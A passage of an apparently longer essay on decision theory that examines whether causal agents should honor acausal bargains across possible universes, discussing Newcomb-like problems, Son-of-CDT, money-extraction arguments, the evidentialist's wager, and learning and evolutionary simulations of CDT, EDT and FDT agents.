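If an agent can choose a policy as if it hadn't yet learned how a coin landed, it might also choose one as if it hadn't yet learned that it exists. Some people have proposed that agents should honor a universal bargain covering every set of values an agent might have had, including those of agents who never came into existence. Armstrong argues that the reasons for abandoning CDT don't support this proposal.

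Suppose a fair coin decided whether universe A would contain a triangle-lover or a sphere-lover. It came up triangles, and there is no sphere-lover anywhere. Under the bargain, whichever agent exists gives up 1 unit of what it values to make 3 units of what the other would have valued. Judged by the number of triangles expected before the toss, the bargain is worth

½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1

But the triangle-lover only ever loses 1 by honoring it. Armstrong writes that insurance against never existing "always arrives too late". Unlike an agent facing counterfactual mugging, the triangle-lover couldn't have bound itself before the toss, because it didn't exist then.

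So neither a causal nor an evidential agent would install a successor that honored the bargain, since both already know they exist when they rewrite themselves. A UDT agent would honor it only if it judged policies from a standpoint before the toss. Armstrong shows that an agent without such a standpoint has no motive to adopt one. He doesn't show that an agent with one would be reasoning badly, because it would be following the policy that looked best from that standpoint.

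He allows some exceptions. If somebody simulated both possible agents beforehand and let them negotiate, an agent that thought it might be one of the simulations could benefit from agreeing. An agent could also benefit from honoring the bargain if a large network of existing agents enforced it. And if every possible world is real, the sphere-lover exists somewhere, and a deal with it is ordinary acausal trade. In Tegmark's multiverse, there may be no merely possible partners to exclude. An evidential agent would then have to decide how much weight to give each partner, which was one of Ebtekar's original worries.

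## Does a causal agent have reason to go further?

A causal agent still takes both boxes from anyone who scanned it before its first rewrite, and still makes no spheres for universe B, however often it rewrites itself. But it might reconsider CDT and conclude that the theory was mistaken all along. One argument for this is that the agent already wants to abandon CDT in many situations.

### Wanting to become a one-boxer

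Defenders of CDT reply that having reason to become a certain kind of agent doesn't show that such an agent is rational. A large enough reward or threat can give someone reason to become almost any kind of agent. The father who takes the drug in Parfit's robbery is an example of what Parfit called "rational irrationality". A blog post titled *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* makes a similar point against FDT by imagining a demon that pays a billion dollars to everyone who follows CDT or EDT. An FDT agent that heard about the demon in time would have reason to change, but that wouldn't show that FDT was wrong.

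Gibbard and Harper took the same view of Newcomb's problem. They argued that if someone is good at predicting behavior and richly rewards predicted irrationality, then irrational people will be rich. David Lewis agreed in his 1981 paper *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, named after the question that one-boxers like to ask. On this view, one-boxers usually end up richer because they usually face a full box, but they would get $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if they took both boxes. Two-boxers usually face an empty box and get only $1,000, but they would get nothing if they took that box alone.

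Greene thinks people sometimes misread this reply. Gibbard, Harper and Lewis can agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that the predictor responds only to the act, and still think the act is irrational. Greene says anyone who judges acts by their causal effects should accept that rational agents end up worse off here, without blaming the predictor.

Not every causalist is comfortable with that. Spohn, who devised the dependency equilibrium, defended two-boxing from 1976 and accepted the usual answer that the predictor rewards irrationality. In Spohn (2012), *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, he writes that this answer has come to sound "self-pitying" to him, and that a form of rationality must be a poor one if it leads to such complaints.

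The behavior of Son-of-CDT supports the causalist on one point, which is that the original agent had nothing to correct by its own standard. Someone who discovers a mistake in their arithmetic will correct last year's accounts as well as this year's. But Son-of-CDT takes one box if the predictor scans it at 8 a.m. and both boxes if an equally accurate predictor scanned it at 6 a.m. If it was a mistake to ignore what an accurate predictor would foresee, it was a mistake in both cases. The agent seems to have adopted a useful disposition only for the cases in which adopting it had good effects.

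### Judging a theory by its followers' success

The case for calling the change a correction needs another basis, and many people look for one in results. If two agents have the same goals, beliefs, abilities and luck, and one regularly gets more of what it wants, it seems odd to call the other more rational. Schwarz describes this as the main argument for FDT, although he rejects it. Its supporters measure the rationality of a pattern of behavior by how good it is for the agent.

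Greene considers a test of a decision theory unfair if it rewards agents for following the theory rather than for what the theory leads them to do. This rules out an apparent counterexample, the demon who pays followers of CDT and EDT, since such a demon could make any theory successful. Greene compares the demon to somebody who poisons all the patients taking a flu treatment and none of those taking a placebo. The placebo group would do better even if the treatment worked. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard. Greene also assumes that the agents have accurate beliefs and unlimited time to think, so that a theory doesn't look bad merely because its followers were misinformed or rushed.

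Accepting this argument wouldn't commit a causal agent to EDT. Greene concludes that EDT's success doesn't generalize, because its followers end up as poor as causal agents when box B is transparent and give up smoking without benefit in the lesion problem. Someone who rejected CDT because its followers were poor would have the same reason to reject EDT, and would want a theory that recommends taking one box in both Newcomb problems and smoking in the lesion problem.

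The argument also has a limit that matters for trade between universes. Greene judges a decision theory by what adopting it causes, counting from the moment an agent could adopt it. If a predictor made her forecast before the agent was born, the agent's theory couldn't have influenced her. One-boxers may still end up richer than two-boxers, but Greene says this reflects the process that produced the agents, not how well they decide. By the same reasoning, a triangle-lover's theory gets no credit for triangles in universe B, because adopting it causes nothing there. If we instead compared how the followers of different theories fare across the multiverse, whatever the cause, agents that make spheres might do better. But a causal agent would object that this comparison assumes the evidential standard.

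Greene reviews several theories that try to link rationality more closely to success, and they differ in how much further they would take a causal agent. Edward McClennen's "resolute" agent sticks to a plan it has resolved on. If it first hears of Newcomb's problem when it is already standing in front of the boxes, it does no better than an ordinary causal agent, because it had no chance to resolve on a plan beforehand.

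The philosopher David Gauthier first proposed that people should carry out any plan that was best when they adopted it. He later limited this to plans whose execution leaves them better off than if they had never committed themselves. The hitchhiker who pays $1,000 in town is better off than if he had never promised, because without the promise he would have died. If someone threatens to spend $100 punishing a neighbor and the neighbor ignores the threat, carrying it out leaves him worse off than if he had never made it. Gauthier's later theory therefore supports keeping assurances but not carrying out threats. It would also rule out paying in counterfactual mugging, since an agent that sees the coin land tails would be $100 better off if it had never committed itself to paying.

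Meacham's proposal goes further. He suggests that agents follow whatever comprehensive strategy would have looked best given their earliest beliefs, before they had any evidence at all. An agent with no evidence doesn't know the date, so it can't assume that a predictor has already examined it. Let t be the probability, judged from that standpoint, that the agent is choosing its strategy before the prediction. If the predictor is almost perfect, a strategy of one-boxing is better by about

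$1,000,000 × t − $1,000

so the agent takes one box if t is above one in a thousand. This could lead it to leave the thousand behind even for the 6 a.m. predictor. But Greene doubts that there is any definite answer to how likely an agent with no evidence should think it is to be living before a certain date. If there is an answer, the agent's choice could change just because the prediction took place earlier in history, although one-boxers would still be the ones getting rich. And doubt about the date doesn't help with universe B, which the agent can't influence at any time.

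Some of the disagreement may be about words. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks that academic philosophers and LessWrong writers differ largely over which questions are interesting and what words like "right" mean. Someone who asks which act has the best effects, given what is already settled, will call Son-of-CDT a causal agent's clever investment. Someone who asks what sort of agent it is best to be may call it a correction, though an incomplete one. But even if people agreed on the vocabulary, the two agents would still behave differently when they met the 6 a.m. predictor.

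### Treating the decision as a cause

Spohn offers a causal agent a way to one-box without rewriting itself or abandoning CDT. He explains it with the philosopher Gregory Kavka's 1983 toxin puzzle. A scientist will give you $10,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. She checks your intention with a brain scanner, and if you have it, she pays whether or not you later drink. By noon tomorrow the scan will be over, so you will have no reason to drink. You know this now, so it seems that you can't intend to drink.

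Spohn separates the decision from the act. If you decide before midnight, your decision causes both the scanner's reading and your drinking the next day. A causal agent deciding at that point should count both effects. The $10,000 outweighs a few hours of sickness, so it decides to drink, and at noon it drinks without reconsidering.

Spohn treats Newcomb's problem the same way. If the agent has already decided when the predictor observes it, its decision causes both her prediction and its act. One-boxing is then the better decision by ordinary causal reasoning, without anything influencing the past. Spohn still thinks that people with the smoking gene should smoke, because the gene causes both the cancer and their desire to smoke. He would say otherwise only if the desire caused cancer by some other route, and in that case he thinks a rational person wouldn't have the desire.

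The obvious objection is that most people facing Newcomb's boxes have only just heard about them, so they can't have decided earlier. Spohn answers that they may have been committed all along without having thought about it, just as most people have believed for years that there are no polar bears in Africa, although the question never came up. An agent that deliberates in front of the boxes may discover that it was always committed to taking one box. Spohn admits that this sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account. The account also doesn't help a causal agent that has no such commitment, since deciding now can't cause it to have been committed when the predictor examined it.

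If Spohn is right, a reflective causal agent could do better than Son-of-CDT in some cases involving old scans, because those scans may have recorded a decision that was already in place. But his argument still needs a causal path from the decision to the prediction, and no such path runs from the triangle-lover's decision to universe B.

### An offer that loses money

A causal agent can say in its defense that it never loses money in Newcomb's problem. It always leaves with at least $1,000, and its only complaint is that other people received better offers. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe a case where the agent can't use this defense, because it could decline at no loss but chooses to pay.

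A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer wouldn't take. She is right 75% of the time, and both of them know it. Whichever box the buyer takes, it holds money only if she was wrong, so buying it is worth

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

An evidential agent therefore buys neither box.

A causal agent treats the contents as fixed. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities it gives to the seller's having predicted that it would take box 1 or box 2, and p₀ the probability that she predicted it would take neither. Box 1 holds money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them must be one half or more. Buying that box appears to be worth at least

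0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

and the agent pays. As soon as it has done so, it can infer from its own choice that the box is probably empty. It now values what it bought for a dollar at 75 cents, and it knew beforehand that this would happen.

The seller can make a profit even if she predicts correctly only slightly more than half the time, by adjusting the prize. With 51% accuracy, for example, she could put $2.02 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer would expect to gain at least a cent but would lose about a cent on average. Because the seller profits, she also has a reason to look for causal agents.

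One defense of CDT is that a rational buyer would be unpredictable. People are often predictable even when they try not to be. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that has reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. A program that always does the same thing in the same circumstances is completely predictable to anyone with its code. A buyer with a coin could choose at random, but the seller could watch for the coin and empty both boxes if she saw it. Tossing the coin would then cause the boxes to be empty, so a causal agent wouldn't toss it.

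Another defense is that decision theories aren't meant for such peculiar cases. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, the case causalists use to explain what is distinctive about their theory.

### Paying to avoid oneself

The loss in this example is only an average, and the dispute between CDT and EDT is partly about how to calculate averages. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add a step that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's offer for 20 cents. The buyer can't commit on Monday to any later choice.

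On Monday, a causal agent expects to buy a box on Tuesday. It expects whichever box it buys to be empty three times in four, because it treats its future choice like any other event that the seller has predicted. It therefore expects to lose 25 cents on Tuesday and pays 20 cents to avoid this. It could have kept the 20 cents by refusing on both days. An evidential agent would also pay on Monday if it knew it would follow CDT on Tuesday.

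A puzzle from the philosopher Arif Ahmed raises the same difficulty. An agent first chooses between one-boxing and two-boxing, then bets on whether the predictor predicted its choice correctly. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque one holds $100 if she predicted one-boxing. The agent can bet that she was right, which wins $25 or loses $75, or that she was wrong, which wins $75 or loses $25.

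| | She predicted one-boxing | She predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-box, bet she was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One-box, bet she was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Two-box, bet she was right | $25 | $25 |
| Two-box, bet she was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

A causal agent that thinks the predictor is nearly always accurate will bet that she was right, so it ends up in the first or third row. But it knows before it begins that the fourth row pays $50 more than the first whatever she predicted, and that the second pays $50 more than the third.

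In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz defends the causal agent by saying that it controls only its present choice and should treat its later choices as it would somebody else's. Two people who defect in a prisoner's dilemma could also have done better together, but neither could have brought that about alone. On this view, the buyer who pays 20 cents on Monday resembles someone who pays to keep a careless friend away from a bad bargain.

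Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that a causal agent can defensibly change its mind about binding itself to one-boxing, because it loses its influence over the box once the predictor has looked. But the agent's influence doesn't change between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller made her prediction on Sunday. The agent's view of the purchase changes only because the choice is now its own. The comparison with a careless friend doesn't help with the original offer, which involves a single choice and nobody else to blame.

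Rewriting itself on Monday wouldn't save the agent either. Suppose it is certain that it will buy a box and thinks it is equally likely to buy either one. It expects to lose 25 cents if it leaves the choice until Tuesday, and nothing if it binds itself to refuse. But it expects to gain 50 cents if it binds itself to buy box 1, because it reasons that this can't change what the seller did on Sunday, so the box has an even chance of holding $3. So it binds itself to buy box 1. If the seller is still right 75% of the time about what the agent finally buys, the agent loses 25 cents on average, as before. If it could have rewritten itself before Sunday, and the seller had examined the new version, it would have bound itself to refuse. Son-of-CDT therefore has the same weakness here as in Retro Blackmail.

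An agent could partly fix this without rewriting itself, by always following the policy it would have chosen earlier. It would turn down the seller's 20-cent proposal, because refusing on both days is clearly better than paying. But it would still lose money on the original offer if its first decision came after the prediction. It would also need a rule for which earlier moment counts. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine an agent that decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, is scanned by a predictor on Friday, and faces Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. If the agent follows the policy that looked best at its first decision, it takes one box only because the peppermint decision came before the scan. Without that decision, its first choice would come after the scan, and it would take both boxes.

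The buyer could also keep the causal standard but consider several sets of probabilities, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and another on which box 2 is probably empty. It would judge each act by its lowest expected payoff across them. It would then buy neither box, since each looks like a bad purchase on at least one set. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since that is better by $1,000 on any set of probabilities. Oesterheld and Conitzer call their offer a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT, and it gives a causal agent a strong reason to change something. But it doesn't force the agent to treat its choices as evidence about what it can't affect. An agent that made only this repair would still make no spheres, because defecting saves it 1 unit on any set of probabilities.

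### Hedging between two theories

An agent that finds some of these arguments persuasive might be unsure which theory is right. In *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021), the philosopher William MacAskill and four co-authors suppose that such an agent handles this doubt much as it handles other doubt, by weighting what is at stake under each theory by its confidence in that theory. They argue that if the world is large and the agent cares about everyone in it, it should usually act as EDT recommends, even if it thinks CDT is considerably more likely to be right.

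The triangle and sphere trade shows why the size of the world matters. Suppose there are N other agents whose choices resemble the triangle-lover's. Half of them want spheres and half want triangles, and each is one percentage point more likely to cooperate if the triangle-lover does. A sphere-lover who cooperates adds 3 units of triangles, and another triangle-lover who cooperates removes 1. According to EDT, cooperating is therefore better by

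0.01 × N × (½ × 3 − ½ × 1) − 1 = 0.01N − 1

According to CDT, it is worse by 1, however many other agents there are. If the agent's confidence in EDT is e and its confidence in CDT is 1 − e, it cooperates when

e × (0.01N − 1) > 1 − e

or e > 100/N.

| Number of similar agents | Gain from cooperating according to EDT | Loss according to CDT | Confidence in EDT needed to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
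| 1,000 | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 9,999 | 1 | 0.01% |

An agent that was 95% sure of CDT would defect if there were 1,000 others like it and cooperate if there were 10,000. An agent can therefore cooperate with agents in universe B while remaining mostly convinced that its choice makes no difference there.

The calculation depends on measuring both theories' stakes on the same scale. A critic could object that each theory only ranks acts, so we can't compare the size of a gain according to one with the size of a loss according to the other. One might instead treat the theories equally by setting the difference between cooperating and defecting to 1 for each. The agent would then cooperate only if it was more than 50% confident in EDT, and the number of other agents wouldn't matter.

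A good reply is that CDT and EDT agree about what triangles are worth, and assign the same value to any act whose only connections with the rest of the world are its effects. In other cases, they disagree about which probabilities to use. So it is natural to give a triangle the same value under both theories, which isn't possible for two moral theories that value quite different things. A determined causalist may still object that triangles that merely correlate with the agent's act give it no reason to perform that act, so it is strange for a slight doubt about this to outweigh a triangle that the agent would certainly lose. The objection becomes more pressing as N grows, because eventually almost any confidence in EDT is enough to outweigh that loss. If N is infinite, the sum may not have a definite value.

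The wager also works only for agents that care about benefits to strangers and whose doubts about CDT can affect their choices. A person who cares only about their own money gains nothing extra when more agents like them benefit strangers. A program that always picks the act with the best causal effects might examine the case for EDT, judge it 30% likely to be correct, and go on defecting, because its calculation doesn't use that judgment.

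### Several places to stop

mako yass expected a causal agent to correct its theory in the end, which suggests that agents with different theories will come to agree as they improve. The opposite view is that decision theory has several fixed points, or reflectively stable theories, and that UDT and Son-of-CDT are both among them, at least in fair environments. An agent that starts with CDT and changes only when its present theory recommends it will reach Son-of-CDT and stop there.

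Two people who disagree about whether a coin is biased will usually come to agree if they watch enough tosses, unless one of them began certain that the coin was fair. A causal agent is like the person who began certain, because it gives no weight to a connection between its choice and an outcome unless the choice causes the outcome. It can watch one-boxers get rich, and even predict correctly who will be next, without finding any reason to one-box. It already agrees with an updateless agent about these facts, so more facts of this kind won't lead them to agree about what to do.

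One could reply that the difference won't matter for long. Predictors will examine the new agent and forget the old one, so Son-of-CDT will come to behave almost exactly like an FDT agent. The ultimatum game shows how the difference could persist. One player proposes how to divide $10, and if the other refuses the offer, neither gets anything.

Suppose the proposer is a causal agent and the responder is an updateless agent that can predict it. The responder adopts a policy of refusing any offer below $9.99 because it predicts that the causal agent will then offer $9.99. The causal agent does so because it sees that the policy is already in place and that it can keep either one cent or nothing.

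Suppose the causal agent can build a successor before it makes its proposal. The responder has worked out how the causal agent would reason about successors and has decided to refuse less than $9.99 from whatever it builds. The causal agent treats that decision as fixed, because its choice of successor can't affect it. A successor that insisted on an even split, which the agent might prefer, would get nothing, and one that offered $9.99 would get a cent. The agent therefore builds the one that offers $9.99, as the responder expected. That successor has no reason to change itself either, so its descendants keep offering $9.99.

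This requires the responder to know a lot about the proposer's history. A successor that could hide its origins, or pass for an agent that had always been updateless, might get a better bargain. Even a small doubt about the successor's history could be enough. Suppose there is a probability r that the responder would examine the successor afresh and accept an even split because the successor wouldn't offer more. Insisting on $5 would then be worth $5 × r, which is more than a cent if r is above one in 500, so a causal agent would build a stubborn successor.

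It is also unclear whom the responder should count as a descendant. A causal agent can create new agents in many ways, and an updateless agent might have had a causal designer. If the responder demanded $9.99 from every agent with a causal agent among its ancestors, many would refuse, and it would get nothing from them. It has to pick out the agents whose policies come from a causal agent's calculation that one cent is better than nothing.

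## Do learning and selection favour non-causal choice?

An agent's way of deciding can also change even if the agent finds no reason to change it. A trainer may reward some of its acts and not others, or the descendants of the most successful agents may gradually take over a population.

### Repeating whatever worked

The simplest way to learn is to repeat whatever has worked well before, a rule known as the law of effect. Oesterheld (2018) shows in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* that an agent following this rule through a series of Newcomb-like problems ends up choosing as EDT recommends. He calls the proof trivial but notes that the result surprises many people.

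Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem many times, with a predictor who predicts each choice with 99% accuracy, and records its winnings. The average approaches $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. An evidential agent would calculate the same values in advance, because the average over rounds with a particular choice estimates the expected winnings conditional on that choice. So the learning agent comes to take one box without forming any view about what causes the money to be there.

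A causal agent could use the same records to compare the two choices separately for rounds where box B was full and rounds where it was empty. Two-boxing would then pay more in each group. The records aren't enough to settle which comparison to use, because nobody can observe what the other choice would have paid in a particular round.

When box B is transparent, even a simple learner compares its acts in this way if it keeps separate records for full and empty boxes. It learns to take both boxes when it sees B is full, as an evidential agent would, and full boxes become rare.

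### When the predictor knows the agent's habits

Oesterheld's result depends on what the predictor foresees. A learner has to experiment, and a predictor who knows only what the learner usually does won't foresee the experiments. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study agents in this position in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. Reinforcement learning means training an agent by rewarding it. Ordinarily, the reward depends on the situation and the act. In their problems, it can also depend directly on the agent's policy, meaning the probabilities with which the agent chooses each act.

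Their everyday example is a self-driving car. If a car drives cautiously on some days and aggressively on others, and nobody can tell which kind of day it is, a trial may show that caution prevents accidents while adding little time to journeys. But once other drivers know that this type of car is always cautious, they may cut in front of it, making its journeys much longer than they were in the trial.

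Their version of Newcomb's problem uses small payoffs. Let x be the probability with which the agent takes one box. The predictor knows x and fills the opaque box with that probability, so one-boxing pays 10x on average and two-boxing pays 5 + 10x. The policy as a whole pays

x × 10x + (1 − x) × (5 + 10x) = 5 + 5x

| Probability of one-boxing | Average from one-boxing | Average from two-boxing | Average for the policy |
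|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

The best policy is always to take one box. But whatever the agent's policy is, its records will show that two-boxing pays 5 more.

Bell and colleagues study "value-based" learners, which estimate how much reward each act will bring and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. Suppose such a learner keeps trying every act, and its estimates become accurate if its policy settles down. They prove that it can then settle only on a ratifiable policy, one that takes only acts that are best given that the agent has that policy. If another act were better, the learner would eventually estimate that it was better and change its policy. Always two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy in the table, so if the learner settles down, it settles on two-boxing. A learner could settle on one-boxing only if it stopped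 experimenting before it found out what two-boxing pays.

The same reasoning applies to a learner playing against a copy of itself, if the copy has the same policy but randomises independently. A policy is then ratifiable only if it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to follow it. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players learn to defect.

This doesn't contradict Oesterheld's result. Bell and colleagues note that if the predictor foresees each act with a fixed accuracy, Newcomb's problem becomes an ordinary learning problem, and the averages then favor one box. What matters is how often the predictor foresees an experiment. Suppose she foresees the agent's actual choice in a share m of rounds and otherwise assumes that it will do what it usually does. With Nozick's payoffs, a habitual one-boxer that tries taking both boxes gets an average of

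m × $1,000 + (1 − m) × $1,001,000

which is less than its usual $1,000,000 if m is above one in a thousand. A habitual two-boxer that tries taking one box finds that it pays better above the same threshold. For a trade with the triangle and sphere payoffs, between partners who can see the results, m must be above one third. A predictor could foresee experiments if, for example, she had the program that generates the agent's random numbers.

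### Learners that never settle

Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if the rewards and the agent's next situation vary continuously with its policy. A learner may still fail to reach it. In a problem called Death in Damascus, Death goes to whichever city he predicts the agent will choose, Damascus or Aleppo, and the agent survives only by choosing the other. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to pick each city half the time. But some learners nearly always take whichever act currently looks best. If such a learner usually stays in Damascus, Death waits there and Aleppo starts to look better. The same happens in reverse once it usually goes to Aleppo, so it never settles on a policy.

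Other learners choose among acts more evenly at first and gradually come to favor the best. In simulations of a version where meeting Death in Aleppo is less bad, these learners reliably found the best policy, going to Aleppo two thirds of the time, as long as they reduced their randomness slowly enough. Reducing randomness slowly doesn't always help, however. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three acts in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each equally often, but a learner close to that policy tends to move away from it. They also simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the same policy, where a win is worth 1 and a loss is worth −10. The learners drifted from one act to another in cycles that grew longer, though Bell and colleagues don't prove that they never settle.

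A learner could avoid some of these failures by estimating the payoffs of whole policies instead of single acts. In the Newcomb example, it would learn that its average payoff rises with x. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites the results of Bell and colleagues as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. It builds a learner for simple Newcomb-like problems that plans for whichever of its hypotheses gives the lowest expected payoff. The designers of such a learner make the same change that a causal agent makes for itself when it chooses a policy.

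### Competition within a population

Selection acts on whole agents, so it can favour a disposition even if each resulting act looks like a mistake at the time. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) simulates populations in which high-scoring agents are more likely to reproduce and low-scoring agents are more likely to die. In each generation, 1% of the population reproduces, 1% dies, and 0.1% changes type at random.

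One game is a prisoner's dilemma. Players get 7 each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. A third of the 10,000 agents always defect, as causal agents would, a third always cooperate, and a third follow FDT. Before choosing, each player receives a signal that identifies the other's type correctly 90% of the time. FDT agents cooperate when the signal indicates another FDT agent and otherwise defect. In the first generation, the average scores are:

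| Type | Expected score |
|---|---|
| FDT agent | 6.8 |
| Defector | 6.1 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 3.1 |

FDT agents came to dominate the population, and did so again in six runs with randomly chosen payoffs. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, the FDT agents always defected and did no better than the defectors. They came to dominate once its accuracy reached about 65%. A rough calculation gives a similar threshold. Let p be the accuracy of the signal and q the probability that a partner who looks like an FDT agent really is one. Cooperating with that partner gains 6pq − 3, so pq must be above one half. If only FDT agents and defectors remain, in equal numbers, p must be above about 0.64.

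Topper concludes that FDT agents can invade a population of causal agents but not the other way round. When causal agents started with a large majority, though, FDT agents took over only if there was random mutation. Without it, causal agents continued to outnumber them by about nine to one.

The model also leaves out mimics, agents that give off the signal of an FDT agent and then defect. In a population consisting entirely of FDT agents, each scores 6.7 on average, because they sometimes misread each other. A mimic would score

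0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4

and would spread. FDT agents are therefore safe from invasion only if their signal is hard to fake. Topper thinks that people give away enough in their faces and manner for this kind of cooperation to have evolved, which is plausible, but people also evolved to deceive each other.

Another game is the transparent Newcomb problem, with 10,000 in box B, 1,000 in box A and a 99% accurate predictor. An FDT agent expects 9,910 and a causal agent expects 1,100, so FDT agents quickly took over, even when the starting population was all causal agents. With random payoffs and accuracies, FDT agents dominated in three of six runs. Topper left out evidential agents, but they would have taken both boxes here and done as badly as causal agents.

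In the last game, players try to guess two thirds of the average guess, where guesses run from 0 to 100. Some players guess at random. In the first round, the causal agents guess 23.68 and the FDT agents guess 21.05, which is exactly right. The population ended up 78% FDT and 22% causal. This result is weaker evidence about the theories, because Topper's causal agents ignore the other causal agents when they estimate the average. A causal agent can predict what its copies will guess, even though it believes it can't affect their guesses. Topper acknowledges that this part of the model is rather shallow.

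None of the causal agents in these games could rewrite themselves. In the transparent Newcomb problem, the predictor examines each agent shortly before it chooses, so Son-of-CDT would have taken one box and earned as much as an FDT agent. Selection of this kind therefore favors agents that do well when their choices are predicted, but it needn't favor agents that take non-causal dependence into account.

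### Are causal agents selected out?

Ebtekar worried that natural selection would eliminate agents that spend resources on other universes. Others on the forum have replied that selection favours such agents. They argue that causal agents die out because they can't cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, and evidential agents because they don't pay in Parfit's hitchhiker. They conclude that the survivors will decide more or less as FDT recommends, and so will trade across the multiverse.

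The claim that learning and selection favour non-causal choice is reasonable for dealings within one world. Its supporters point out that successful nations and companies are often open about how they make decisions, or bind themselves with public rules, because trustworthiness is profitable. But a causal agent can also recognise these advantages, since contracts and reputations affect what others do.

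Trade with universe B is different, because selection can favor a trait only through consequences that reach the agents who have it, or their descendants. If the triangle-lover makes spheres, its neighbors in universe A see it give up resources and get nothing back. Any triangles in universe B are too far away to help it survive or reproduce. Suppose that making spheres reduces an agent's rate of reproduction by 1% in each generation. After 500 generations, the ratio of sphere-makers to others will have fallen to

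0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

of what it was at the start. This happens even if every partner in universe B keeps its side of the bargain. A learner faces the same problem within its own lifetime. If its reward depends on the triangles it can count, making spheres always costs it 1 unit, and the law of effect teaches it to stop. So although this kind of learning leads to EDT in Newcomb's problem, it does not teach an agent to make the trade that EDT would recommend.

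One could reply that selection often produces dispositions broader than survival requires. People may care what happens to a spaceship's crew after it crosses an event horizon, though nothing that happens there can affect their descendants. A general willingness to cooperate with similar agents might likewise extend to other universes. But an agent that cooperated only where benefits could return would do just as well in its own universe, without spending resources on spheres. The broader disposition survives only if the narrower one is hard to acquire or making spheres barely reduces reproduction. If the reduction were 0.01% instead of 1%, the ratio of sphere-makers to other agents would still be at 95% of its starting value after 500 generations.

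Some participants also doubt that selection will continue once a civilization controls its own design. If they are right, selection would no longer eliminate or produce traders, and whether traders existed would depend on what the designers wanted.

A trainer could also reward an agent for consequences that never reach either of them. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent whose overseer calculates how good each act is and rewards the agent accordingly. Either the agent's decision theory or the overseer's may describe the agent's behavior, depending on the situation. An evidential overseer who thinks the choices in the two universes are linked strongly enough will score making spheres above refusing, so an agent that does whatever earns the highest score will make spheres. A causal overseer will score refusing higher. Training can therefore produce an agent that trades with other universes,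 but only because the overseer already believes it should.

### An agent that learns from its own acts

In the work discussed so far, evidential behavior comes from rewards. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) instead design an agent that treats its own acts as evidence from the start. They build on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal learner that considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. AIXI learns as though it were outside its environment. The new agent's hypotheses are about whole "universes", each including its own behavior and its surroundings. After each act, it updates its beliefs about which universe it is in, just as it does after an observation.

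A prisoner's dilemma with the paper's payoffs illustrates the difference. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets nothing. Suppose an agent begins with these probabilities:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Agent defects | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Suppose an agent updates its beliefs about its partner on its own act. If it cooperates, it infers that its partner will cooperate with probability 0.8, and its expected payoff is 1.6. If it defects, it infers a probability of 0.2, and its expected payoff is 1.4, so it cooperates. A causal agent with the same beliefs does not update them on its own act. It assigns a probability of 0.5 to its partner cooperating, whichever act it chooses. Its expected payoff is therefore 1 from cooperating and 2 from defecting, so it defects.

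The paper measures "functional similarity" by how much information the agent's policy carries about its environment, including other agents. In this example it is about 0.28 bits, and it would be zero if all four probabilities were equal. Two agents can be similar because they have a common origin, like two AIs built from the same model, or because they have found the same solution to a similar problem. The paper proves that an agent that gives simpler universes more weight will always expect some similarity, because a universe whose inhabitants resemble each other takes less information to describe.

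The agent's predictions become accurate if its hypotheses include the universe it is in. This is hard to guarantee when that universe contains other agents that are also making predictions, and much of the paper is about constructing a large enough set of hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents approach an equilibrium in which each does what is best given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices relate to the others'. Such an equilibrium can include cooperation even when a Nash equilibrium would not. However, some of these beliefs may never be tested. In the older theory that the paper extends, experience corrects only what agents believe about events that happen. Two agents that always defect might never find out whether one's cooperation would have coincided with the other's.

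None of this shows that intelligent learners must become evidential. The paper describes a causal version of its agent, which updates its beliefs on what it observes but not on what it does. It sets this version aside because the evidential one can cooperate in more situations and is closer to current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and can't easily represent an intervention from outside.

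The agent would not necessarily trade with universe B either. It maximizes the rewards it expects to receive in its own observations. Making spheres might be evidence that a similar agent far away is making triangles, but the agent would never observe those triangles, so they would not count unless its designers gave it a different goal.

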